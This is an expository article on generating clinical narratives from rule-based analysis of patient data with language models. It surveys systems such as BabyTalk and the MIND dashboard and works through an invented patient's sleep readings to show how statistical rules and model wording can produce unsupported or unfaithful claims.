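# Writing Clinical Narratives from Rule-Based Data Analysis with Language Models, and Checking Their Faithfulness

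## Turning patient data into text: terms and earlier systems

Data-to-text generation is the automatic writing of prose from measurements and other structured data. Weather forecasting is a well-established use. In medicine, its main purpose is to save reading time. Before a follow-up visit, a psychiatrist may have several weeks of sleep and step counts from a patient's watch, a series of questionnaire scores, a transcript of the last session and her own notes. One of the clinicians who helped Zou, Ryu and colleagues (2026) design *MIND*, a dashboard for mental health care, estimated that reviewing all this usually takes about five minutes. *Data-to-text summarisation of patient records* (Scott, Hallett and Fettiplace, 2013) gives seven to ten minutes as the length of a whole general practice consultation in the UK, so time spent reading the record leaves less time for the patient.

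Intensive care has the same problem at a much higher data rate. Monitors may sample up to ten physiological variables every second, almost a million measurements per patient per day. Yet junior staff, who give most of the immediate care, spend only about 5% of their time looking at the displays, according to Hunter, Gatt and colleagues in *Using Natural Language Generation Technology to Improve Information Flows*. Graphical displays are the most common remedy. A review of the field, *Patient Information Summarization in Clinical Settings*, found them in 53 of 128 publications and short textual summaries in 41.

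In some newer text-generation systems, fixed rules analyze the data and a language model writes up the results.

### Findings, claims and faithfulness

An invented patient has low mood. Her watch recorded 7.4, 7.1, 7.6, 7.2, 7.5 and 7.0 hours of sleep on the nights before her last visit, and 6.2, 5.9, 6.4, 6.0, 6.3 and 4.1 hours on the nights after it.

*Rule-based analysis* applies fixed thresholds, statistical tests and code to data, and it always gives the same output for the same data. For these nights, a rule that compares averages gives 7.3 hours before the visit and 5.8 after it. The structured result is a *finding* (some papers call it a "data fact"). It includes a type (change in average), a time (the two runs of six nights), values (7.3 and 5.8) and a direction (down). A *language model* is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict which words come next. Given the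 finding, it can write "She has slept about an hour and a half less per night since her last visit." The *narrative* is the final text that the clinician reads.

A narrative can mix correct and incorrect statements, even within a sentence, so it is useful to check each *claim* separately. A claim is the smallest statement that can be true or false by itself. Suppose the model writes, "Sleep is steadily worsening, averaging 5.8 hours, and is driving her low mood." This sentence makes three claims, or four counting the assumption that her mood is low. The average is correct. The claims about worsening and about the cause of her low mood are *unsupported claims*, which the source data or findings do not back, whether or not they are true. Many authors call these hallucinations. "Steadily worsening" conflicts with the readings because sleep dropped once, between the two runs of nights, then stayed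 between 5.9 and 6.4 hours for five nights before a single night of 4.1. Poor sleep may well be lowering her mood, but twelve sleep durations cannot establish that. The sentence also has an *omission*, a finding that the reader needed and the narrative leaves out. It does not mention that the patient used to sleep 7.3 hours, or that one night was far shorter than the others.

*Faithfulness* is agreement between the narrative and the data or findings behind it. A narrative can be faithful to the findings but not to the data. Suppose a rule fits a straight line through the six nights after the visit. The line falls by about 17 minutes a night, so the rule outputs a downward trend, and a model writes "sleep has been falling since the visit." That sentence is faithful to the finding but misdescribes the nights, because the line is practically flat without the last one. A narrative can also be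 faithful to both the data and the findings and still be wrong about the patient. If the watch's battery died at three in the morning, the raw data, the finding and the narrative all give 4.1 hours of sleep, but she may have slept for six. A program that compares the narrative with the findings will miss both of these errors, because it can only catch errors made in the writing.

### The classical pipeline

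Programs wrote clinical text from data well before language models could, using rules at every step. Reiter (2007), in *An Architecture for Data-to-Text Systems*, gave this approach its classical form, a four-stage pipeline. In a retrospective blog post with the same title, Reiter (2022) wrote that identifying the types of reasoning was as important as constructing the pipeline.

The first stage, signal analysis, uses standard algorithms to suppress noise and look for patterns in the numbers, such as spikes and trends. Interpretation then uses knowledge of the field to turn the patterns into messages and look for links between messages, such as one event causing another. Content selection, which the technical papers treat as part of "document planning", picks the messages that the text will mention. The last stage is wording, and the simplest method is to use a *template*, a fixed sentence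 with blanks that code fills with values. For example, the system that Scott and colleagues built for cancer records has a template of the form "Patient had *procedure* which revealed *clinical problem*", where the values could be a biopsy of the left breast and cancer.

BabyTalk, a project at the universities of Aberdeen and Edinburgh, was the most ambitious early medical use of the pipeline. It aimed to summarise neonatal intensive care data for nurses, doctors and parents. *Automatic generation of textual summaries from neonatal intensive care data* (Portet, Reiter and colleagues, 2009) describes the project's first system, BT-45, which summarised about 45 minutes of one baby's care.

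*The Importance of Narrative and Other Lessons from an Evaluation*, by Reiter, Gatt and colleagues, gives an example based on a baby's data from 13:30 to 14:10. Signal analysis picked out spikes and falls in the traces for blood gases, oxygen saturation and temperature. Staff had also logged three attempts to insert a line into a vein, each followed by a removal. The interpretation stage merged those six entries into one event, a failed line insertion lasting from 13:53 to 14:09. Content selection ranked events by medical importance and dropped most of the oxygen and carbon dioxide spikes. The wording stage then produced a sentence about "3 failed attempts to insert a peripheral venous line at 13:53".

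### Text against graphs

BabyTalk followed an experiment, recounted in *When a Graph is Poorer Than 100 Words* (van der Meulen, Logie and colleagues, 2008), in which 40 neonatal doctors and nurses chose treatment actions after seeing a baby's data either as graphs or as a summary written by human experts. They chose more of the appropriate actions with the summaries, though most preferred the graphs. Some of the summaries had taken several hours to write, too long for a ward to rely on them. Van der Meulen and colleagues repeated the experiment with BT-45's text as a third format.

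Thirty-five staff of the neonatal unit at the Royal Infirmary of Edinburgh, including all its junior and senior doctors, took part in a room away from the ward. Each person worked through 24 scenarios from the records of real former patients, eight shown as graphs, eight as human-written text and eight as computer-generated text. The experimenters rotated the formats across participants. Nobody told the participants that a computer had written some of the texts. They had three minutes per scenario to tick any of 18 actions, including doing nothing. The score was the share of appropriate actions ticked minus the share of inappropriate actions ticked. For example, someone who ticked one of two appropriate actions and two of 13 inappropriate ones would score 1/2 − 2/13, or 0.35.

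Human text scored 0.39 on average, a statistically significant improvement over both BT-45's text (0.34) and the graphs (0.33). The average time to the first appropriate action ranged from 73 to 79 seconds across formats, with no clear difference between them.

These differences are small. Human text scored 0.06 higher than graphs, with standard deviations of 0.11 to 0.14 between participants, and the test across all three formats just missed the usual significance threshold (p = 0.06). An analysis by scenario instead of by participant gave much stronger evidence in favour of human text. The results may also be biased towards human text, because the three clinicians who wrote the summaries had also drawn up the list of appropriate and inappropriate actions. They had agreed to describe and not interpret, and a computer scientist checked their drafts for lapses, but they may still have emphasised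 the readings that mattered for their own answers. The study did not find a difference between BT-45 and graphs among 35 people, but this does not show that the two are equal. The result is still respectable, since the staff used such graphs routinely and the computer's text was new to them.

### Why the computer's text fell short

Portet and colleagues attributed BT-45's weaker results particularly to its poor reporting of time and lack of a good narrative. Reiter and colleagues looked for the causes in the texts, participants' remarks and the scores for each kind of scenario. BT-45's texts scored about as well as the human-written ones on five of the eight kinds and much worse on the other three.

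| Main action the scenario called for | Human text | BT-45 text |
|---|---|---|
| Adjust monitoring equipment | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| Manage temperature | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| No action | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Adjust breathing support (CPAP) | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Adjust ventilation | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Remove breathing tube | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Suction | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Support blood pressure | 0.45 | 0.55 |

Each row rests on only three scenarios, but the texts partly explain the large gaps. BT-45 gave low importance to readings that looked like sensor faults and mostly left them out, which is sensible except when staff need to fix the sensor. It did poorly on temperature because it described each channel separately, although a baby's core and peripheral temperatures are more informative together. Over the 24 scenarios, BT-45 wrote 18 paragraphs that mentioned only one of the two temperatures, while the human writers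 wrote three. In the uneventful scenarios, where the right response was to do nothing, BT-45's text lacked an overview. A human wrote that a baby "is warm centrally" where BT-45 printed "Core Temperature (T1) = 36.4".

Participants also complained about gaps in the story. In the summary for 13:30 to 14:10, blood oxygen suddenly decreases to 8.1 and then, two sentences later, suddenly decreases to 9.3. Between the two falls, the reading had risen sharply to 19, but BT-45 omitted this rise because it had correctly classed it as a sensor fault. Both statements are faithful to the data, but without the rise between them they make no sense to a reader.

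A fully rule-based system can also write unfaithful sentences, as BT-45's handling of time shows. When BT-45 merged several events into one, it gave the start time of the first. This did little harm when three attempts to insert a line all failed. But if the third attempt had succeeded, at 14:08, BT-45 would have written that the line went in at 13:53, 15 minutes too early.

Choosing the same facts as the experts would probably not have fixed all of these problems. BT-45 and the human writers mentioned quite different events, but their scores were no closer where their choices were more alike. Two discourse analysts at Edinburgh who compared the texts thought the main difference was that the human writers linked related events into a coherent whole. BT-45's texts also had no conclusion.

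### BT-Nurse on the ward

The next BabyTalk system, BT-Nurse, covered a whole twelve-hour nursing shift and ran at the cot-side on live records. It wrote about breathing and circulation, two of the ten physiological systems in a full shift summary, and produced its text in less than a minute. In a two-month test at the Edinburgh unit, nurses found 90% of the summaries understandable, 70% accurate and 59% helpful (Hunter, Freer and colleagues, 2012, *Automatic generation of natural language nursing shift summaries in neonatal intensive care*).

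Hunter, Freer and colleagues explain in *BT-Nurse* that the figures come from 165 judgements by 54 nurses on 148 summaries. Nurses could agree, disagree or stay neutral on whether a summary was understandable, accurate and helpful. "70% accurate" therefore means that nurses agreed the summary was accurate in 70% of the judgements, not that 70% of the statements were correct. They were neutral in 24% and disagreed in 5.5%. The team could not score the texts against human ones because nurses on such units do not write detailed handover reports.

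The nurses' comments are more informative about what went wrong. The team split them into 237 points, of which 109 were about missing content, 46 about incorrect content and 11 about the language. Many of the requests for more content were about subjects outside BT-Nurse's scope, such as nutrition, but omissions were still a common complaint without those. One nurse wanted the summary to include the fact that a very small baby had a size 2.0 breathing tube. BT-Nurse never reported tube size, because it usually does not matter. Another nurse was pleased that the program had detected a change in heart rate that the nurse had missed.

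Most of the incorrect content came from software bugs. Some summaries listed resolved problems as current because the program misread a database table. Other errors were in the patient record itself, which remained an obstacle. The record was designed mainly for display to staff, who can work around missing times and free text, but a program needs explicit handling for each. For example, when nobody had entered the time of an intubation, BT-Nurse estimated it from the hourly ventilator observations. Hunter and colleagues had warned in an earlier overview of BabyTalk that staff log most events after they happen and some before. A finding that depends on such a time is partly a guess even before the program generates any text. The 2012 paper concluded that a deployable system would need considerable further engineering.

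Rule-written text did better when it was compared with full patient records. Scott and colleagues asked 21 clinicians, nine of them final-year medical students, ten factual questions about each of two cancer patients. Each clinician had the hospital's full records for one patient and computer-written summaries for the other. They answered 80% of the questions correctly with the summaries and 75% with the records, a difference that was not significant, but the summaries cut the time to answer by about half. The study covered only two patients, and looking up facts is easier than choosing a treatment.

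### What language models changed

All these systems required a lot of manual work. BabyTalk's developers were building a vocabulary of about 1,800 concepts and drew their medical rules from long sessions with a consultant neonatologist and a senior nurse. Scott and colleagues could add a new surgical procedure to their system without new grammar, but a new type of event required more handwritten rules. Some experimental participants still found BT-45's descriptions awkward.

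A language model saves developers most of the work of specifying wording. It can put two temperatures into one sentence, or write "warm centrally" for a run of normal values, without a hand-written grammar for either. Developers can also adapt it to a new kind of record with far less work. *Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation* (2026) applies the method to neonatal intensive care, where BabyTalk was used.

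When language models replaced the handwork, systems lost the guarantee that each sentence came from a rule. Rule-based sentences could still be false, as the line insertion at 13:53 shows, but their errors were traceable. A programmer could find the rule that printed the start time and correct it for every later summary. There is no such rule to correct for "steadily worsening", and the model may describe the sleep findings faithfully on one run and unfaithfully on the next. Next-word prediction also doesn't confine the model to the findings it received. Short sleep and low mood often appear together in clinical prose, so a causal verb between them is a likely continuation whether or not the data contain a cause. Developers could test a rule-based system's wording once, before release, but each new narrative from a language model has to be compared with the findings.

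## How rules turn measurements into findings

Checking a narrative against its findings is only useful if the findings are right. MIND, the dashboard that Zou and colleagues built for mental health clinicians, shows how a system turns raw readings into findings and where the analysis can go wrong before any text is written.

A psychiatrist, psychologist or counsellor would use MIND to catch up on a patient before or during an appointment. It shows short statements on cards, such as that the patient now goes to bed earlier, and clicking a card opens the charts and note passages behind it. Zou and colleagues chose to describe the data instead of predicting from them. Many earlier projects trained models to detect depression or stress from phone and watch data, but the models barely generalise from one dataset to another, and a predicted label does little to help a clinician choose a treatment.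 The clinicians who helped design MIND also cautioned against diagnostic uses. They thought AI could usefully summarise subtle patterns that they might overlook, as long as they could trace each statement back to the raw data.

### From clinical notes to questions

MIND uses text from clinical notes and session transcripts, and numbers from questionnaires and *passive sensing*, which is the data a phone or watch records without effort from the patient. Sensor readings typically arrive daily, questionnaire scores weekly, and notes and transcripts once per session.

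Zou and colleagues tested the system on simulated patients built from GLOBEM, an open dataset of real people tracked between 2018 and 2021. They used six questionnaire measures, which cover anxiety, depression, stress and positive and negative mood. They also used eleven daily sensor measures: distance travelled, time at home, regularity of routine, phone unlocks, screen time, awakenings, total sleep, bedtime, wake time, inactive periods and steps.

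Seventeen series are too many to describe in full, so MIND uses the text to choose which ones to examine. A language model called the Inquirer reads the notes and transcripts, especially any plans for the coming weeks, and writes questions that the clinician is likely to have. Another language model, the Planner, uses the list of available measures to decide whether the data can answer each question and, if so, which measures to examine. Suppose the last note about the invented patient reads "tired during the day, review sleep next time." The Inquirer might write "Has her sleep changed since the last visit?" and the Planner might choose total sleep, bedtime and awakenings. The Planner should drop a question about her relationship with her sister, because none of the seventeen measures relates to it.

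The system therefore uses language models before it applies any rule. The Inquirer may write different questions on different runs, and the rules test only the measures that the Planner picks.

### Five types of finding

MIND stores each finding as a 4-tuple of type, time, value and attribute. The attribute is a word for the finding's direction or character, such as "decrease" or "dip". Zou and colleagues took five types from a twelve-type taxonomy in data visualisation research and wrote a template for each.

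| Type | Time | Value | Attribute | Template | Found by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Two periods | Average of each | Increase, decrease, remained stable | The average *measure* *attribute* from *value* (*period*) to *value* (*period*). | Rules |
| Trend | One period | None | Rise, fall, stable, cyclic, variable, no trend | The *measure* showed *attribute* trend from *start* to *end*. | Rules |
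| Outlier | One period | The unusual reading | Spike, dip | An anomaly was detected for *measure* on *date*, which *attribute* to *value*. | Rules |
| Extreme | One date | The reading | Max, min | The *measure* reached its *attribute* value of *value* on *date*. | Language model |
| Difference | Two dates | Both readings | More, less | The *measure* was *value* on *date* and became *attribute* at *value* on *date*. | Language model |

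Code fills in the templates for all five types. Zou and colleagues wanted sentences instead of code notation because another language model reads the findings next. They used templates so that no model could alter a finding while putting it into words.

Rules compute the other findings and a model writes them up, but for extremes and differences, a language model receives the table of raw readings and looks for anything worth reporting. Whenever it needs a reading, it calls a fixed script that fetches the value from the dataset, which reduces the risk of an invented number.

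The lookup helps keep the reported values correct, but it doesn't control which values the model chooses to report. With twelve nights, the model could report a difference between any of 66 pairs. "The total sleep was 7.6 hours on night 3 and became less at 4.1 hours on night 12" contains two correct readings, but it compares the patient's best night with her worst. Those nights differ by 3.5 hours, while the median night before the visit was only 1.2 hours longer than the median night after it. Looking up a reading also doesn't establish that it is the lowest in the series. That requires comparing it with every other night, which a line of ordinary code could do reliably.

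### Three rules applied to twelve nights

For a comparison, MIND splits the readings at the last visit and applies the *Mann-Whitney U test*, which uses only the order of the readings, not their size. Pairing each of the patient's six nights before the visit with each of the six after it gives 36 pairs. U is the number of pairs in which the later night is longer. If nothing had changed, U should be near 18. Here it is 0, because her longest night after the visit (6.4 hours) was shorter than her shortest night before it (7.0 hours).

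The test then calculates how often chance alone would give such a result. There are 924 ways to divide twelve nights into two groups of six. Only two separate the short nights from the long ones completely, one with the short nights before the visit and one with them after it. The two-sided *p-value*, the probability of a result at least this extreme in either direction if nothing had changed, is therefore 2/924, or about 0.002. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant. SciPy, one of the Python libraries MIND uses for its tests, does this exact calculation by default when either group has eight or fewer readings and no two readings are equal. Otherwise it uses an approximation.

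The *Mann-Kendall test* looks for a consistent rise or fall within one period. It compares every pair of nights in the period and computes S, the number of pairs that rise minus the number that fall. The six nights after the visit make 15 pairs, of which six rise and nine fall, so S is −3. An unbroken decline would give −15. Random orderings of six nights produce an S at least as far from zero as −3 about 70% of the time (p ≈ 0.7), so the rule detects no trend. The 4.1-hour night affects this test less than a straight-line fit, because the test uses only the fact that the night was the shortest, not how much shorter it was.

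MIND has two further checks for trends. It looks for cycles using autocorrelation, the correlation between a series and a copy of itself shifted by some number of days. It labels a series stable or variable using the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean.

Outlier detection starts by removing regular patterns. *Seasonal-trend decomposition* splits a series into a slow trend, a repeating cycle and a remainder. It uses LOESS, which fits a smooth curve to a short stretch of data at a time. MIND then looks for unusual values in the remainder. Without this step, the rule might flag a regular Sunday lie-in as a spike.

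To decide what is unusual, MIND uses the *median absolute deviation* (MAD), the median distance of the readings from their own median. Six nights are too few to estimate a weekly cycle, so the calculation here skips the decomposition and uses the hours of sleep directly. The median after the visit is 6.1 hours. The six nights are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.2 and 2.0 hours away from it, so the MAD is 0.2. Each night then gets a modified z-score:

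modified z = 0.6745 × (reading − median) / MAD

The constant makes the score roughly comparable to a number of standard deviations when the data follow a bell curve. For the last night, the score is 0.6745 × (−2.0) / 0.2, or about −6.7. Iglewicz and Hoaglin (1993), in *How to Detect and Handle Outliers*, suggest flagging scores beyond 3.5 in either direction, so the night is a clear outlier. The other five scores are all between −1.1 and 1.1. An ordinary z-score, which uses the mean and standard deviation, would be only −2.0, because the short night lowers the mean and inflates the standard deviation. With six readings, an ordinary z-score can never go beyond 2.04 in either direction, so a cutoff of 3 would never flag anything.

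### The findings for the sleep data

The rules produce the comparison, trend and outlier below. The extreme and the difference are examples of what the language model might select.

| Finding | Template sentence |
|---|---|
| {comparison, (nights 1–6, nights 7–12), (7.3, 5.8), decrease} | The average total sleep decreased from 7.3 hours (nights 1–6) to 5.8 hours (nights 7–12). |
| {trend, nights 7–12, none, no trend} | The total sleep showed no trend from night 7 to night 12. |
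| {outlier, night 12, 4.1, dip} | An anomaly was detected for total sleep on night 12, which dipped to 4.1 hours. |
| {extreme, night 12, 4.1, min} | The total sleep reached its min value of 4.1 hours on night 12. |
| {difference, (night 3, night 12), (7.6, 4.1), less} | The total sleep was 7.6 hours on night 3 and became less at 4.1 hours on night 12. |

None of the five types can express a cause, so no set of readings can produce a finding that poor sleep is causing the patient's low mood.

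The 4.1-hour night appears in three of these findings and affects a fourth, since the average after the visit would be 6.2 hours without it. If the watch's battery died at three that morning, one bad reading has distorted all four findings, even though they may look like four separate pieces of evidence that her sleep is poor.

### Neighbouring nights are not independent

Rule-based analysis is deterministic, so its results are repeatable but not necessarily correct. A rule that doesn't suit the data will make the same mistake on every run.

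The Mann-Whitney test is for independent samples, as SciPy specifies. The p-value of 0.002 is calculated as if all 924 arrangements of the nights were equally likely, but a cold or a deadline may shorten sleep for several nights in a row even when nothing lasting has changed. Complete separation between two runs of nights is then much more common than 2 in 924. If the patient's sleep came in spells of three nights, her twelve nights would be closer to four independent readings, two on each side of the visit. Four readings have only six possible arrangements, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value would be 2/6, or 0.33.

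Researchers call this dependence serial correlation or autocorrelation. It is likely to be strong for readings taken close together and weaker for weekly ones, according to *Accommodating Serial Correlation and Sequential Design Elements in Personalized Studies*, so it is a greater risk for MIND's daily sensor data than for its questionnaires. Ignoring it can double or even triple the number of false positives in simulations described in *The Problem of Auto-Correlation in Parasitology*. Those simulations used levels of correlation found in real parasitology data, so the increase may be different for sleep data.

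Whether serial correlation produces false positives depends on the study design. *Disentangling personalized treatment effects from “time-of-the-day” confounding in mobile health studies* examines patients who perform a task with and without medication. If they do both every day and the analysis pairs the results by day, positive correlation makes t-tests too conservative. If the two conditions come in no particular order, the correlation does no harm. MIND's comparison fits neither case because it sets nights before a visit against nights after it, so any slow drift in sleep will look like a change at the visit.

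Even formal research often overlooks autocorrelation. *N‐of‐1 trials in clinical research*, a review of trials that test treatments on a single patient, cites a survey in which 83.8% of medical publications ignored it.

The Mann-Kendall test has the same weakness. *pyMannKendall* (Hussain and Mahmud, 2019) describes the Python package that MIND uses for this test and warns that autocorrelation leads to misinterpreted trends. The package includes several corrected versions of the test, so a developer could switch to one by changing a function call. The correction would still need enough readings to estimate the correlation. Within each run, the patient's longer and shorter nights mostly alternate, which gives no sign of spells, but six nights are too few to rule them out.

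### Many tests, few readings

With seventeen measures and two significance tests for each, MIND could run up to 34 tests per visit, in addition to its outlier checks. The Planner reduces that number by choosing relevant measures. If nothing had changed and each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, 34 tests would produce 1.7 false findings on average. The chance of at least one would be 83% if the tests were independent, but they aren't, because some measures overlap. Three of the seventeen are the total score and two half scores of the PHQ-4, a four-question survey of anxiety and depression. A chance rise in the depression score also raises the total, so it can produce two false findings. MIND's next stage gives priority to significant findings, which saves the clinician's time but also gives priority to findings that arose by chance.

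Zou and colleagues describe no correction for the number of tests. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.0015 for 34 tests. The drop in the patient's sleep would not meet that threshold, even though she slept less on every night after the visit than on any night before it. With six nights on each side of the visit, the p-value can't fall below 0.002, so no change in her sleep could pass, however large. A clinician who knows to expect a few false leads might reasonably prefer them to missing a real change.

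Questionnaires are more likely to cause the opposite error. *Fundamentals of Nonparametric Statistical Tests for Dental Clinical Research* points out that the Mann-Whitney test always gives a p-value above 0.05 when there are seven or fewer readings in total. Suppose the patient fills in the depression half of the PHQ-4 every week and has a visit every three weeks. Her scores are 0, 2 and 1 before the last visit and 5, 4 and 6 after it, on a scale from 0 to 6 where anything above 3 suggests depression. The p-value is 0.10, so a rule that converted every non-significant result into "remained stable" would report no change in a patient who had become much worse.

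### Missing and faulty readings

The Mann-Whitney and Mann-Kendall tests can be run when nights are missing. For the cycle and outlier checks, MIND fills gaps by *linear interpolation*, which draws a straight line between the readings on either side. Filling gaps this way can hide a night that the outlier rule should find.

Suppose the watch recorded nothing on nights 10 and 11. A straight line from 6.4 hours on night 9 to 4.1 on night 12 gives 5.6 and 4.9 hours for the missing nights, but the patient slept 6.0 and 6.3. Night 12 now looks like the end of a gradual decline, so its modified z-score shrinks from −6.7 to −2.1 and the rule no longer flags it. If the calculation had left out the two missing nights, the score would have been −5.3. MIND does keep the gaps in the data it sends to the dashboard, so a clinician who opens the chart can see that the watch missed two nights. The gaps may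 not be random, since someone who can't sleep may take the watch off.

Recorded readings can also be wrong. Iglewicz and Hoaglin treat an outlier as a reason to look for a cause, which may be a badly calibrated instrument, a recording error or a real event. In one of their examples, a wrong instrument setting spoiled four of 20 measurements, but only one stood out, at 17.64 among values near 7.5. An outlier rule could catch the night the battery died, but it would miss a watch that counts half an hour of reading in bed as sleep every night.

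Outlier rules also raise false alarms. Iglewicz and Hoaglin calculate that a single reading from a bell curve has about a 0.1% chance of being three or more standard deviations above the mean. For the highest of 40 readings, the chance is 5.3%, and for the highest of 100 it is 12.6%. Eleven sensor measures produce about 330 readings a month. If those readings are independent, the same formula gives about a 36% chance that at least one will be that high, even if nothing unusual has happened to the patient.

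### Choosing the period and the cutoff

The rules need a period to examine, and a different choice can reverse the findings.

| Rule | Six nights after the visit | All twelve nights |
|---|---|---|
| Mann-Kendall test | S = −3, p ≈ 0.7: no trend | S = −42, p ≈ 0.005: falling trend |
| Modified z-score of the 4.1-hour night | −6.7: outlier | −2.9: not an outlier |

MIND looks for trends and outliers between the last visit and the present, which works well for this patient. Applied to all twelve nights, the same rules would report a falling trend and no dip. The Mann-Kendall test can't distinguish a single drop from a gradual decline, because both produce many pairs of nights in which the later value is lower. A language model could then write "steadily worsening" and be faithful to the finding.

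Findings also depend on the cutoffs used. The default significance level of 0.05 in PyPI's *pyMannKendall* documentation and the 3.5 cutoff for modified z-scores are both conventions. The label "stable" or "variable" depends just as much on the cutoff. The coefficient of variation for the nights after the visit is 15%, but only 3% without the last night, so with a cutoff of 10%, including that night would change the label from "stable" to "variable".

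Statistical cutoffs don't measure medical importance either. With enough nights of data before and after a visit, a ten-minute loss of sleep could be highly statistically significant on the Mann-Whitney test.

### A rank test reported through averages

MIND's comparison template prints two averages, but the Mann-Whitney test doesn't calculate averages, so its result can contradict them. Suppose a patient's daily step counts for the eight days before a visit run from 5,100 to 5,800 in increments of 100. Over the next eight days, her counts run from 4,100 to 4,700 in the same increments for seven days, then reach 20,000 on a day trip. The test finds a significant decrease (U = 8, p ≈ 0.01), while her average rises from 5,450 to 6,350. If the attribute came from the test and the values from the averages, the template would report that her steps "decreased from 5,450 to 6,350".

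Zou and colleagues describe the test as a way to find differences in medians, but *Analyzing lognormal data* explains that this is accurate only if the two sets of readings have distributions of the same shape. The test can even give a small p-value when the means and medians are equal and only the spread differs, according to *t-tests, non-parametric tests, and large studies*. A patient whose sleep became more erratic, but not longer or shorter on average, might then get a finding about her average sleep.

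In the sleep example, the median falls by 1.2 hours and the average by 1.5. If the last night had been 5.8 hours instead of 4.1, the average after the visit would have been 6.1 hours, and if it had been 1.0, the average would have been 5.3. U would be 0 and the p-value 0.002 in every case, so the test supports the claim that her nights became shorter but not the specific average of 5.8 hours.

The 4-tuple records none of these reservations. It leaves out the p-value, the number of nights and the share of readings that MIND filled in. It also omits the size of a trend, so a loss of five minutes a night and a loss of half an hour a night can produce the same sentence. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that MIND does not formally quantify uncertainty in the source data or the final statements, and they leave the clinician to judge how much weight to give each statement. The clinician can at least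 open the chart, but the language model that writes the narrative receives the same sentence about a decrease from 7.3 to 5.8 hours whether the averages come from six nights or sixty.

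## What the language model does with the findings

MIND's analysis stage produces findings as template sentences. Language models then use these findings to write the *insights* shown on the dashboard's cards, which are short statements that each draw on one or more findings. The writing takes several steps, and Zou and colleagues used GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, for all of them.

### Combining findings

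Two models first combine the findings. The Guided Synthesizer receives each question from the analysis stage, along with the findings that might answer it, and writes an insight in reply. The Exploratory Synthesizer receives one large collection of findings and no question, and looks for anomalies that would help with a decision or give the clinician something to raise with the patient.

Both models can group and connect the findings freely. Suppose the invented patient's depression score rose during the weeks when her sleep fell. "Her sleep fell and her depression score rose" is faithful to the two findings, but just changing the connecting words, as in "Her depression score rose because her sleep fell", adds a cause that neither finding contains. Zou and colleagues also warn that the model may connect clinically unrelated findings.

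A model may even connect two things, such as poor sleep and low mood, because they usually go together, whether or not they do in this patient. In *WearableQA*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested language models on multiple-choice questions about the wearable records of 200 real people. Some questions asked how strongly two signals were associated in one person's data. A model could answer from general knowledge when the signals were related almost by definition, such as steps and active energy use, but it needed the data for pairs such as resting heart rate and stress. GPT-5.4 got 63% of the near-definitional pairs right but only 15% of the others, although the associations were equally strong and random guessing would give 10%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% and 94%, so not every model has this weakness. Lee and colleagues didn't test GPT-4.1, and their models read daily values instead of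 findings.

The synthesizers also label each insight as biological, psychological, social, or a combination of these. Clinicians can filter the dashboard by label, so selecting "psychological" hides a sleep insight labeled only as biological.

### Significant findings first

If any finding for a question is statistically significant, MIND passes only the significant ones to the Guided Synthesizer. If none are, the model receives them all and writes an insight from up to six.

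For the invented patient, this filter would pass the drop in sleep from 7.3 to 5.8 hours to the model because it is significant. It would leave out the finding that sleep showed no trend after the visit, which is not significant but is the only finding that contradicts "steadily worsening". It would also leave out an unchanged bedtime, which a clinician would want to know about because shorter sleep with the same bedtime suggests broken sleep or early waking.

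When no finding is significant, the fallback has the opposite effect. Every question that the data can answer still produces an insight, however weak the findings, and MIND keeps all of these guided insights. Keeping them makes sense, because "no clear change in her step count" is useful to a clinician who had planned to ask about exercise. But the template sentences contain no p-values. If her average went from 5,400 steps to 5,100 with a p-value of 0.6, the model might write that her activity is unchanged or that it has fallen, and the test establishes neither. Either card would look the same as one based on a significant finding. Giving the model all the findings for a question, each marked as significant or not, would reduce both problems.

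### At least 15 exploratory insights

The Exploratory Synthesizer has to return at least 15 insights, and four to six of them reach the dashboard. Asking for more insights than needed and then choosing among them is a reasonable way to get variety, because a model asked for five might return five versions of the most obvious one.

However, the quota is the same for every patient. Every series has a highest and a lowest reading, so seventeen measures can supply 34 extremes, and they form 136 pairs. A model can easily find 15 things to write about a month in which nothing happened, and at least four of them will reach the clinician. Choosing the most interesting ones makes this worse, because the most striking of 15 chance patterns will look much more meaningful than a typical one.

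To build their benchmark, Lee and colleagues also searched wearable data for patterns, but they used only those that passed strict checks. A correlation had to be at least 0.5 in size, with the same sign in both halves of a 28-day window. It had to reappear in at least 80% of 30 random resamples of the days and remain when any single day was removed. They also looked for the same patterns in data from mismatched people, where any association is due to chance, and used this to keep the estimated share of false discoveries to 20% or less. Six nights are too few for most of these checks, but removing single days would still help here. The drop in the patient's average sleep remains clear without the last night.

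### Fewer than 15 words

Both synthesizers must keep each insight to fewer than 15 words of plain language. The faulty sentence, "Sleep is steadily worsening, averaging 5.8 hours, and is driving her low mood", and a faithful one, "Average sleep fell from 7.3 to 5.8 hours, with one night of 4.1", both have 13 words and would meet the limit. But the faithful one has no room to add that each average covers only six nights, or that the watch may have failed on the last night. Qualifications are easy to cut from such a short sentence because it reads well without them.

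Brevity may not generally make models less accurate. *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization* (2026) compared concise and detailed prompts and found no difference in factual faithfulness for most models. On reports with altered terms, GPT-5-mini scored 0.859 with concise prompts and 0.851 with detailed ones. It also preserved the reports' degree of certainty equally well with both. A radiology summary probably has more room for caveats than a single sentence, so these results may not apply to a 15-word limit.

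### Merging, paraphrasing and rewriting

A model called the Threader then merges the two sets of insights into one narrative. It keeps every guided insight and chooses which exploratory ones the clinician will see. It might drop an insight about the 4.1-hour night as a repeat of the one about average sleep. Zou and colleagues give no criterion for this choice beyond balancing guided and exploratory insights. The dashboard then places insights that combine types of data, where the model had the most freedom, above plain statements about a single type.

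Next, the Fact Narrator paraphrases the template sentences, which appear when the clinician clicks on a card. This partly undoes the protection the templates gave, because a model now rewords the findings. The paraphrases were longer, and the project's clinical experts thought the additional detail was appropriate. A clearer date or unit is harmless, but "her average sleep dropped sharply" would be harmful, because the finding contains no judgement of how sharp the drop was.

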